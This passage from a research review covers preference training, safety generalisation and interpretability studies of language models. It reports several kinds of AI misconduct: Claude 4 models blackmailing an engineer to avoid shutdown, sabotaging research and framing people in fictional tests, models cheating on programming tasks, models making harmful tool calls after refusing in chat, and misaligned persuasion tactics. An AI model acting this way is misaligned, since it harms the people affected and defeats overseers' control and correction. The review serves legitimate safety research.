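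Other methods target the parts of the network that several languages share. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) trains the shared neurons that matter for safety, and *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) extends this to whole pathways. On MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests, the second method reduced the success rate of attacks in lower-resource languages from 49.5% to 10.8% in one comparison and from 37.8% to 5.7% in another. It also did better on average than DPO and similar methods, which suggests that ordinary preference training only partly uses what the languages share.

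### From neutral conversations to political opinions

People who rate everyday conversations might pass their political and religious opinions on to a model through their ratings. Related research on subliminal learning, published in 2025, gives some reason for concern. A model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too.

In a small, informal experiment, researchers looked for a similar effect in human ratings. They used PRISM, which records each rater's country and separates open-ended conversations from those about values or controversial topics. They kept only the open-ended conversations and selected about 600 pairs of responses per country from raters in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B on each country's pairs with DPO. Leaving out the other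 conversations was the main control, since the models could then hardly learn a country's views from the subject matter of the training data.

The researchers tested the models on 2,556 questions from international opinion surveys. They compared each model's probabilities for the possible answers with how people in each country had answered. If the ratings had passed on national opinions, each model should have matched its own country's answers better than other countries'.

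The four models, each trained on ratings from one country, showed no reliable sign of matching that country's opinions better than those of the other three countries. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, all four scored about 0.74 for American and British opinions and 0.70 to 0.72 for Chilean and Mexican ones. The American model matched its own country better than the other three countries by 0.022, and the British model by 0.021. The Mexican and Chilean models matched their own countries worse, by 0.016 and 0.033. None of these differences was statistically significant. The models' opinions probably came mostly from the base model they shared.

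Differences in style were also small. The researchers compared the American and British models on 22 features of their responses to neutral prompts. Three differed reliably: the American model used more colons and a slightly wider vocabulary, and the British model used more question marks. With 22 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such difference. A classifier using these features to distinguish the two models was right 52.7% of the time, which is no better than guessing given how much its accuracy varied between test runs.

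The null result has several possible explanations. The model was very small, 600 pairs is not many, and the survey had fewer questions with data for Chile and Mexico. And the raters' culture could affect the model only through their choices between responses that other models had written. To check whether the method could detect transfer, researchers could train the same model on the controversial conversations that this experiment left out. If its survey answers still did not change, the original result would be weak evidence about neutral ratings.

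### Refusing in chat and acting through tools

An assistant with access to tools can send an email or change a medical record. It does this by writing a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and specifies what it should do. Other software then carries out the call. Most human comparisons for early assistants concerned written answers, so it was unclear whether a model trained to refuse a request in words would also avoid carrying it out with tools.

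Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found that all six leading models they tested sometimes refused a harmful request in their written reply but made the forbidden tool call anyway. This still happened when the instructions emphasised safety.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often a refusal in ordinary chat carried over to tool use in five open models. They wrote matched versions of requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. One version was a plain chat request, and another gave the model tools to do things like make bank transfers or change a student's grade. They used fixed rules to identify unsafe tool calls, such as those that left out a required approval. The first two columns of figures come from the study, and the last is calculated from its overall rate of unsafe calls.

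| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

The third column would contain only zeros if refusal had transferred completely, and would roughly match the fourth if it had not transferred at all. Llama and Gemma were about half as likely to make an unsafe call on requests they had refused in chat, but a refusal in chat made little difference for Qwen. Command R's low rates are less reassuring than they look, because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

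The versions with tools also mentioned specific tools, so the change in wording may explain some of the gap. Adding safety reminders to the system prompt reduced the gap. Gemma made unsafe calls on 25% of the requests it had refused in chat with a neutral system prompt, and 3% with reminders. For Qwen, the rate fell only from 63% to 39%. The models could evidently apply the rule to actions to some extent, but often didn't without a reminder.

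Anthropic found a similar gap in 2025 in models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. According to the paper's abstract, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, RLHF with ordinary chat prompts made the models behave well in chat, but misaligned behaviour continued in tasks where they acted as agents. More varied safety training reduced the problem.

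### Teaching Claude with examples and reasons

Anthropic found a related problem in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down when working as agents in fictional tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, training for other skills might have produced it as a side effect, or safety training might not have covered such situations. They favour the third explanation. Most of Claude 4's safety data came from standard RLHF on chat, with no agentic tool use.

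Kutasov and colleagues argue that in such a gap the model treats the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaves as it predicts an AI in that story would. In one scenario, the model misbehaved considerably more often when they gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits the persona selection model. They also found that misbehaviour fell when they improved the safety data and did not rise during further reinforcement learning. These two findings are weaker evidence about the cause, because better safety data could also correct a fault introduced elsewhere, and the further training used only environments aimed at harmlessness.

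Kutasov and colleagues used SFT in most of their experiments. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios that gave it an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, it took the harmful option 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of similar scenarios in which the assistant did not take that option lowered the rate only to 15%. Selecting the examples with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even less well. The researchers think this model, which had learned to score responses, was also poor at scoring behaviour in such situations.

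Next, they changed how the assistant explained itself. While generating the examples, they added instructions about values such as honesty, transparency and respect for human decisions, then removed them before training. The assistant still declined the harmful option, and it was now more likely to discuss its ethical reasons.

| Examples used for SFT | Approximate size (tokens) | Harmful choices in the tests |
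|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant also gives ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The last set of examples was the least like the tests. A user might ask whether a power grid's automatic defences against cyberattacks should have more freedom to act without human approval. The assistant gave advice but faced no dilemma itself. Yet training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced harmful choices as much as training on a 28 times larger set of test-like scenarios.

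Training on the advice data also led to better results on a broader automated test of misaligned behaviour. Training on similar scenarios with safe actions had lowered the rate on the original tests but had not improved behaviour on other measures. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can hide a problem by fixing only the cases that developers test.

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the final step of producing these examples, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without that step, the model chose the harmful option 19% of the time, almost as often as before training. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions had little effect, and the model chose the harmful option 2% of the time.

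Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching reasons works better than demonstrating the right actions alone. But besides asking for reasons, the most effective version of the added instructions described the model as "deeply opposed to deception" and told it to leave final decisions to people. The responses may therefore have expressed specific values more strongly as well as explained them better. An experiment that kept the stated values the same and varied only the explanations would help separate the two effects.

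Surprise may also play a part. In one variant, the researchers trained the model on responses in which the assistant behaved well, but placed before them an instruction that told the assistant to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This reduced misbehaviour further. The method is the reverse of inoculation prompting, because the instruction made the good responses more surprising, so training on them should have taught the model more.

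### Documents and reinforcement learning

Anthropic also trained base models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, before SFT on ordinary conversations. With enough of these documents and stories, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to answer open questions about values better and to blackmail less, so the documents apparently taught them more than how to recite it. However, what the models reported as Claude's beliefs still differed from what they reported as their own.

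A separate experiment changed the prompts used in reinforcement learning, starting from an SFT version of the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4. In the original environments, a user made a harmful request or tried to manipulate the model, with little or no system prompt. Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions to some of these environments and wrote longer, more varied system prompts, but left the user's message unchanged. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human user was always present. Even so, harmful choices in the agent scenarios fell faster during training than with the original environments.

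The post's introduction describes this reduction as substantial, but the results section calls it "small but significant", which is the safer reading. The experiment changed the tools and the system prompts together, so it does not show how much the tool definitions contributed. The model may have learned to associate safe behaviour partly with the appearance of a chat, and training with tools present may have weakened that association.

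The SFT results show what a model can learn from written examples, not from human ratings. The researchers say that using the same prompts in reinforcement learning had similar effects, but they give no figures. All of these results come from a developer's tests of its own models, mostly Sonnet and Haiku, and another company's models could respond differently.

### Whether later training undoes a preference

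A preference should also survive training on other tasks. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train four versions of a Haiku model, including three already trained on the constitution documents. The benefits of the documents and of good SFT data lasted throughout. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it did not train against what the model had already learned.

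*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes a case where the later reward conflicted with the earlier guidance. Models played a persuasion game in which reinforcement learning rewarded only the outcome. Detailed advice in the prompt about acceptable strategies at first reduced misaligned tactics by 6.2% in Qwen3-4B and 13.8% in Qwen3-8B, but the models soon returned to those tactics as training continued.

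In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found much more persistence when models were trained first for safety and then for helpfulness. Plaut used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools, in which most requests are legitimate but carry some risk. In one task, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but does not say by how much. Before the new training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose of 1,500 milligrams twice a day and entered it in the patient's record.

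Plaut tested four open models that their developers had already trained for safety. One of the two judges scored them between 1.4 and 1.7 out of 3 for safety, and between 2.2 and 2.7 for helpfulness. Plaut then trained them with DPO on pairs of attempts at the same task, in which the preferred attempt was much safer or much more helpful. Each model trained on half of the tasks, and Plaut tested it on the other half using a different judge from the one that labelled its training data.

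To measure how much of the improvement in safety survived, Plaut calculated

persistence = [ safety(S, then H) − safety(H only) ] / [ safety(S only) − safety(H only) ]

where S is training for safety and H is training for helpfulness. Suppose a model scores 2.5 after S alone, 1.5 after H alone and 2.34 after S followed by H. Its persistence is 0.84 / 1, or 84%. That was also the average across the four models at both values of β that Plaut tried. In the opposite order, hardly any of the gain in helpfulness survived later training for safety: the averages were 11% and 4%.

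This result differs from earlier findings that further training, even on harmless data, can weaken a chat model's refusals. Plaut suggests that safe and helpful behaviour may overlap more in these tasks. Another possible reason is that the helpfulness training was too weak to change much, which would make the earlier safety gains look durable. Plaut doubts this explanation but did not rule it out. The models' fairly high initial helpfulness scores make it more plausible, because they left less room for improvement than the safety scores did.

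Across all of Plaut's training runs, larger gains in safety came with larger losses in helpfulness, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation. The models did not learn to combine the two, although the training data included attempts that scored well on both, for example by using the tools to find the missing information and then completing the task. Even training for both aims at once did not lead the models to this approach, though Plaut had less data for that test. After safety training, Qwen responded to the metformin request by asking the user to confirm the dose and the drug. That reply is sensible, and it carried over to tasks the model had not seen, but a model could give it after learning only to stop and ask when unsure, without learning how to finish the job safely.

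## Measurements inside the network

A model can respond well to new prompts for several reasons, and researchers may not be able to tell which from its responses. They can also examine the computation that produces the responses, in particular the activations, which are the numbers each layer of the network computes for every token.

If raters preferred accurate answers, internal evidence that a model had acquired this preference would have to meet three conditions. A pattern in the activations should track accuracy rather than bullet points or length. It should do so on varied inputs, including short plain answers, lists of falsehoods and text in other languages. Changing the pattern should also change behaviour, so that suppressing it makes the model more likely to list reasons for the false claim that the sky's colour comes from the sea. To attribute the pattern to preference training,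 researchers must also measure the reference model, since pretraining may already have produced it.

### Looking for the reward in a model's activations

An early attempt to compare what a model had learned from feedback with the feedback itself came from Luke Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*. (Luke Marks is not the Marks who co-wrote the persona selection model.) They needed a reward with known values, so they used VADER, a list of words that people had rated for sentiment from −4 to +4. Their models continued the openings of film reviews, and each text earned

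reward = (sum of its word scores) / 5, limited to between −10 and +10

"Great", for example, scores 3.1, so each use adds 0.62. The three small models trained with PPO were Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m, whose names give their size in millions of parameters.

They then picked the five layers whose parameters had changed most during training, which were mostly late ones. They used sparse autoencoders, the tool that Movva and colleagues applied to preference data, to represent each layer's activations as a few active features. They trained two autoencoders of different sizes for each layer because a feature that appears in both is more likely to be real.

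To estimate the reward implied by the activations, they wrote triples of sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". The implied reward was the distance between the activations for the positive or negative word and those for the neutral one, with a minus sign added for negative words:

implied reward of "great" = + ‖ a(great) − a(okay) ‖

implied reward of "awful" = − ‖ a(awful) − a(okay) ‖

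Here a(·) stands for the autoencoder features. The researchers trained a linear regression probe to predict these values from the features. They then rescaled the values to the range of the reward and compared the probe's predictions with the true word scores.

They also used DPO to train models on HH-RLHF and on a dataset that marks the more toxic response as preferred. These datasets have no word scores, so the probe only had to classify texts as positive or negative. Llama 3 8B produced the contrasting texts by rewriting entries from HH-RLHF.

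| Model | Rank correlation with word scores | Correct sign, positive / negative words | Accuracy, HH-RLHF task | Accuracy, toxicity task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 81% / 92% | 99.92% | 99.88% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 82% / 91% | 100.00% | 99.90% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 76% / 84% | 99.90% | 99.80% |
| Gemma 2B | Not tested | Not tested | 99.97% | 99.88% |

The correlations are very weak. Only Pythia-160m's is statistically significant, and its Kendall's tau of 0.093 means that the probe put about 55% of word pairs in the right order, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-Neo's probe gave "precious" a score of −0.81, although the word's true score is 2.7. The results for signs look much better, but they are hard to reconcile with the weak correlations if both cover the same words, because a probe that gets most signs right should also rank most positive words above most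 negative ones.

The near-perfect scores on the other two tasks show only that the activations distinguish harmless text from harmful text, not which of the two training had taught the model to favour. Both tasks used rewrites of the same dataset, with the positive and negative labels swapped for the toxicity task, and swapping labels does not make two groups of text any harder to tell apart.

The sentiment probe has a similar weakness. A distance has no sign, so the plus and minus signs came from the researchers' labels. Such a probe could work on any model that represents positive and negative words differently, and a base model needs to do that just to predict the text of film reviews. Luke Marks and colleagues compared their probes with a regression that had random weights. To measure what PPO added, they would have needed to apply the same method to the models before PPO.

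In the one causal test, GPT-4 described the autoencoder features and picked out those related to the task, and the researchers set these to zero. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160m and from 2.07 to 1.96 in Pythia-70m, but stayed at 1.43 in GPT-Neo. Some of these features apparently helped produce positive text, but they may have done so before PPO too.

Even a perfect result would be weak evidence about preferences, because this reward depends only on which words appear. The word "great" adds the same reward in "not great" as in sincere praise. A model that learned the reward exactly would therefore have learned a response pattern. The small models may also have missed details that larger ones would learn. The probes were more accurate on words that the trained models wrote often, which makes sense because PPO can only reinforce words that the policy produces.

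### How DPO reduces toxic text

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, compared a model's internal workings before and after preference training. They studied GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. Part of each layer consists of neurons, whose combined output is

Σ f( x · k_i ) v_i

where x is the list of activations entering the neurons and f is a function that stays close to zero for negative inputs. The vector k_i sets which activations make neuron i respond, and v_i is what the neuron adds to the model's internal state when it does.

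Lee and colleagues trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They looked for neurons whose output vector v_i pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Many of these neurons promoted obscenities or insults. Subtracting one of these vectors from the activations at the last layer lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vectors could influence the output.

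The next step was DPO training on the pairs of continuations that Li, Yong and Bach later used in their multilingual study. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuation in each pair normally and the rejected one while the probe steered it towards toxic text, and no rater chose between them. After training, the toxicity score was 0.208.

Training barely changed the toxic neurons themselves. Small changes across earlier layers shifted x, which lowered x · k_i and made the toxic neurons respond less. To check this explanation, Lee and colleagues multiplied k_i by 10 in only seven toxic neurons of the trained model, and its toxicity score returned to 0.458. Training had bypassed the components that produce toxic text but left them in place, which may help explain why further training or unusual prompts can bring back behaviour that a model seemed to have lost.

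Later work confirmed that the components remain but found that bypassing them explains only a small part of the improvement. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took four models before DPO, set the 256 most toxic neurons in each to their average activations after DPO, and left the other neurons unchanged. This produced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium and less in the three larger models (17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2% in Gemma 2 2B).

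The rest of DPO's effect came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of them shifted in the direction that reduces toxicity, and the others shifted the opposite way. Among those that helped, neurons that promote toxic words became less active, while neurons that push the output away from such words became more active. Copying the shifts of all the helpful neurons reproduced 85% of DPO's effect in Llama and 94% in Gemma, and exceeded it in the other two models. It could exceed DPO's effect because it left out every neuron whose shift made the output more toxic.

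Li, Yong and Bach greatly reduced toxicity in mGPT by suppressing 36 neurons. Their result is compatible with that of Yang and colleagues, because a few neurons may be able to control toxicity even if DPO reduces it mostly through other neurons.

The toxicity studies come closer to meeting the three conditions than the sentiment study does. The direction the probe found tracks a kind of content, it works on many prompts, and moving the activations along it changes the output. But pretraining had already produced that direction, and DPO trained the model to avoid it. As in the multilingual study, avoiding toxic language is also narrower than a preference against harming people.

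*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025), a smaller study, found a more concentrated effect. Chaudhury copied activations from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B into its base model, one layer at a time, using 80 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data. Copying a middle layer raised the probability of the preferred response, relative to the rejected one, more than copying other layers did. Four directions in one middle layer's activations reproduced almost the full effect. The study covers only one pair of models and describes the tuned model as a product of SFT in one place and of DPO in another, so it doesn't establish that preference training caused the effect.

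### How many weights change

Another approach is to count the parameters, or weights, that training changes. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after each stage of training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same during reinforcement learning, which they define to include DPO and similar methods, compared with 6 to 15% during SFT. DPO left 81% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and 95% in the 70-billion-parameter one.

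In a further test, the researchers recorded which weights DPO had changed, then repeated the training from the starting model with all other weights frozen. Every weight in the new model was within 0.0001 of its value in the model trained with no weights frozen. The changed weights were spread over almost all layers, and the changes could not be described using only a few directions.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Path Not Taken* that these figures depend on how unchanged weights are counted. Most models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring values is wider for larger numbers. The fixed threshold that Mukherjee and colleagues used can therefore miss real changes to small weights. With a measure suited to the format, reinforcement learning left 36 to 92% of weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6 to 18.8%. When Zhu and colleagues raised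 the learning rate, which makes each update larger, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain why few bfloat16 weights change at each training step. About 99% of weights have a non-zero gradient at each step, so the algorithm computes an update for nearly all of them. But a weight w has to move by roughly |w|/256 before its bfloat16 value changes. For a weight of 0.01, that is about 0.00004, whereas a typical step in reinforcement learning moves a weight by about 0.000003. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which these small steps add up, so the bfloat16 value would change after around 13 steps in the same direction.

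The changes also tend to occur in the same places, which rounding alone does not explain. Zhu and colleagues examined five versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained with different data and algorithms. In one part of a middle layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 0.58 on average, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. The pretrained network seems to influence which weights training changes.

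Both later studies rewarded correct answers to maths or programming problems. The DPO results from Mukherjee and colleagues are more direct evidence about preference training, although the exact percentages depend on the disputed threshold. Counts of changed weights don't show whether a model learned a response pattern or a preference that generalises. In GPT-2 medium, DPO changed every weight very little but more than halved the toxicity of the output.

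### Features before and after reinforcement learning

Features bear more directly than weights on the distinction between form and content, because researchers can sometimes work out what a feature responds to. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, an ACL conference paper, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the features that SFT and reinforcement learning produce. They trained two copies of each base model on the same maths problems, one to imitate worked solutions and the other with rewards for correct final answers. The training used no human preferences.

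Both methods improved maths, but they had different effects on other subjects. The table shows some of the results as percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Model and test | Base | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, common sense | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, common sense | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |

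To compare the models internally, Shi and colleagues used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of several models with a single set of features. For each feature, they calculated

s = tuned weight / (base weight + tuned weight)

where the weights measure how much the feature contributes to reconstructing each model's activations. A feature with s near 0.5 is shared, and one with s near 1 belongs almost entirely to the tuned model. Most features were shared after both kinds of training. SFT produced many features with s above 0.8 and left others that only the base model used, while reinforcement learning produced few at either extreme. This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning stays closer to the original model's behaviour.

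Shi and colleagues then looked for features behind the improvement in other subjects. They selected questions that the model trained with reinforcement learning answered correctly and the base model did not, then identified features that were more active in the trained model on those questions. Across five tests, they found 50 such features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. With these features set to zero, the trained models failed 14 to 46% of the selected questions, depending on the model and test. With the features set to a high value, the base models answered 12.5 to 56% of the questions correctly.

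Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the necessary knowledge and that these features bring it into use. But their choice of questions makes the interventions look more effective. They used only questions that the trained model got right and the base model got wrong, so any disturbance could only lower the trained model's score and raise the base model's. Most of the questions have four or five possible answers. If an intervention merely made the base model drop its wrong answer to a four-answer question and guess among the other three, it would be right a third of the time. Only one of the ten reported gains is far above that. Setting the same number of randomly chosen features to the same high value would be a useful control.

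### Persona vectors

Researchers can also look for directions that correspond to traits, such as sycophancy. To find one, they prompt a model to show the trait and then to show its opposite, record the activations during each set of responses and subtract the averages:

v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

The result is called a persona vector. Adding it to the activations while the model writes (h → h + αv) steers the model towards the trait, and a negative α steers it away. According to Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can also use these vectors to monitor a model's traits. *PERSONA* (2026) found that traits became stronger as α increased, but that even strong steering had limited effect on traits that conflict with safety training, such as self-interest.

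*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* used the method to find out when such directions form. The researchers extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. A base model does not follow instructions to adopt a character, so they described a third person and asked what he would do. In one example, a man called Alex, who intends to cause harm, finds a neighbour's wallet. Usable vectors first appeared 0.22% of the way through pretraining. These early vectors could steer the finished assistant, although the directions later changed considerably.

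The researchers then applied vectors from the base model to the versions from each stage of post-training. SFT reduced the effect of only the impoliteness vector. DPO reduced the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors, and later training with verifiable rewards reduced them only slightly further. Preference training therefore seems to have weakened the effect of existing directions on the model's output, much as DPO did with toxicity in GPT-2.

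The result for sycophancy seems to conflict with the earlier report that base models have only a weak internal signal for it. The two studies may be measuring different things, because a base model can represent a character who agrees with everyone long before it tends to agree with the user.

Steering shows that a direction in the model's activations can cause a behaviour, but not that the model normally uses that direction to produce it. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes experiments in which researchers told models to break character. Traits instilled by fine-tuning persisted, while steering gave inconsistent results across models. Fine-tuning evidently instils traits more robustly than adding a single vector does.

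### The Assistant Axis

Sycophancy is only one trait, whereas the persona selection model concerns the Assistant as a whole character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions while playing 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and calculated an average activation vector for each role. The roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the default Assistant, with consultants and reviewers at the Assistant-like end and ghosts and bards at the other. The roles' positions along this dimension correlated above 0.92 between models.

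Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as a model's average activations as the default Assistant minus its average activations across the roles it plays. Steering away from the Assistant made the models identify more fully with a role. When asked where it came from while playing an economist, Qwen normally replied that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

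Prompts that told the models to play a character likely to help with harmful requests succeeded 65 to 89% of the time. Steering the models along the direction towards the Assistant reduced this rate significantly, and they usually gave a harmless answer instead of refusing.

However, the axis does not measure how good a character is. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers when playing the demon. Moving away from the Assistant lets the model adopt a harmful character but does not determine that it will.

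To see what the axis represented before post-training, Lu and colleagues took it from the tuned models and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as they continued the opening "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, the base models described therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant derives mainly from helpful human characters in the pretraining text, and that post-training added associations such as being an AI.

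The finished models do not always stay near the Assistant end. They remained there in conversations about programming and writing, but drifted away when a simulated user discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. The user's latest message predicted the model's position well. To limit the drift, the researchers changed the activations only when they fell below a threshold, τ:

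h → h − v × min( h · v − τ, 0 )

If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the activations score 2 on the axis, this adds 3v and raises the score to 5. If they score 6, nothing changes. This method, called activation capping, reduced harmful responses to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on the capability tests.

The drift is as informative about preferences as the axis is. If raters' preferences had become a fixed part of how the model works, changing the subject should not weaken them. In these models, safe behaviour depended partly on staying in character. But Lu and colleagues studied finished assistants, so they cannot separate the effects of human ratings from the effects of SFT or other training.

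### A reward subsystem

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) seems to answer the question directly. It reports that a small set of neurons carries information about reward, where a neuron is one number in a layer's list of activations. Xu and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the activations whether the model would eventually solve a problem, then removed the probe's least important inputs. The predictions were equally good with fewer than 1% of the neurons, which they call value neurons.

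They also describe "dopamine neurons", which track changes in the chance of success from one paragraph of reasoning to the next. If a new paragraph raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 30% to 80%, the change is +50 percentage points. A mistake produces a negative change. The neurons are named after brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected.

Setting the top 1% of value neurons to zero in a single early layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reduced its accuracy on maths problems from 75% to between 1% and 37%, depending on the layer. Removing random neurons barely affected accuracy. In a separate comparison using one of these layers, accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed by less than 4 points.

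Xu and colleagues call these interventions preliminary. The selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, and removing such neurons could damage the model for reasons unrelated to reward. Factual recall stayed intact, which is evidence against general damage, but a damaged model may still give short factual answers correctly when it can no longer complete a long calculation.

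The "reward" in this study is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so a neuron that predicts it tracks the model's chance of being right, which is closer to confidence than to what a rater would like. The study does not show that reinforcement learning created these neurons, or that the model wants reward. To test whether neurons track human preferences, researchers could use questions on which raters had favoured a pleasing falsehood over an unwelcome correction. A neuron would predict a higher reward for the correction if it tracked correctness, and for the falsehood if it tracked approval.

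## How finished models choose and behave in use

Researchers can study a finished model without seeing inside it. They can ask it to choose between outcomes and check whether its choices are consistent, or they can examine records of real use. The model's behaviour reflects all of its training, so neither kind of evidence shows by itself what human feedback contributed.

### Fitting a utility function to choices

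If a model has preferences that generalise, its choices between very different things should be consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this in 23 models with 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question, usually ten times, and swapped the order of the options.

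They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model values it. In their formula, a relative of Bradley-Terry called a Thurstonian model, the utility of outcome x varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ(x), with variance σ²(x):

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If two outcomes each have a variance of 0.5 and their means differ by 1, the model should choose the one with the higher mean 84% of the time. The fit is a demanding test because the formula has only two numbers per outcome to predict choices across the 124,750 pairs that 500 outcomes form.

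The predictions were more accurate for more capable models. Larger models were also more decisive and produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would make a quarter of all triples cyclic, but in the largest models fewer than 1% were. Probes could predict an outcome's utility from the model's activations for that outcome alone, and were more accurate in larger models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

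Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have wanted. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny any such preference if asked outright.

### When the format changes

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reached a very different view of models from the same period. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and varied only the presentation, by reversing the order of the answers or asking for an answer's text instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between different countries' answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another test, models compared cover letters rewritten to express contrasting cultural values. Asking for a few sentences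 of reasoning before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions.

They also repeated the comparison of lives across 11 countries with GPT-4o. The model favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found, when it answered on a four-point scale with no neutral option. It chose "No preference" in every comparison when a five-point scale included that answer.

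The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. *Utility Engineering* measures whether a single ranking can summarise forced choices averaged over both orders of the options, while Khan and colleagues measure whether an answer stays the same when the format changes. A model could firmly prefer a fall in global poverty to a kayak and still have only faint leanings about the lives of people in different countries. A forced choice makes the model pick even when its leaning is faint, so those outcomes still get a position in the ranking.

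Mazeika and colleagues found signs of indifference in GPT-4o's choices. When it had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It always took the money when the amount was $10,000 and always took the car when the amount was $1,000. They interpret "always A" as expressing indifference, and counting it as an even split made the utilities fit better. They also found that GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across seven languages and several kinds of rewording, but none of those variations offered a neutral answer.

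GPT-4o's neutral answers do not prove that it was indifferent, either. It may have learned to say that all lives have equal value, in which case the neutral answer could be the response pattern, and the forced choice could reveal a leaning that training had left in place. The forced choice might equally have created a preference out of tiny differences in token probabilities. Researchers have to look beyond stated choices to find out whether such leanings matter.

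### Tests of newer models

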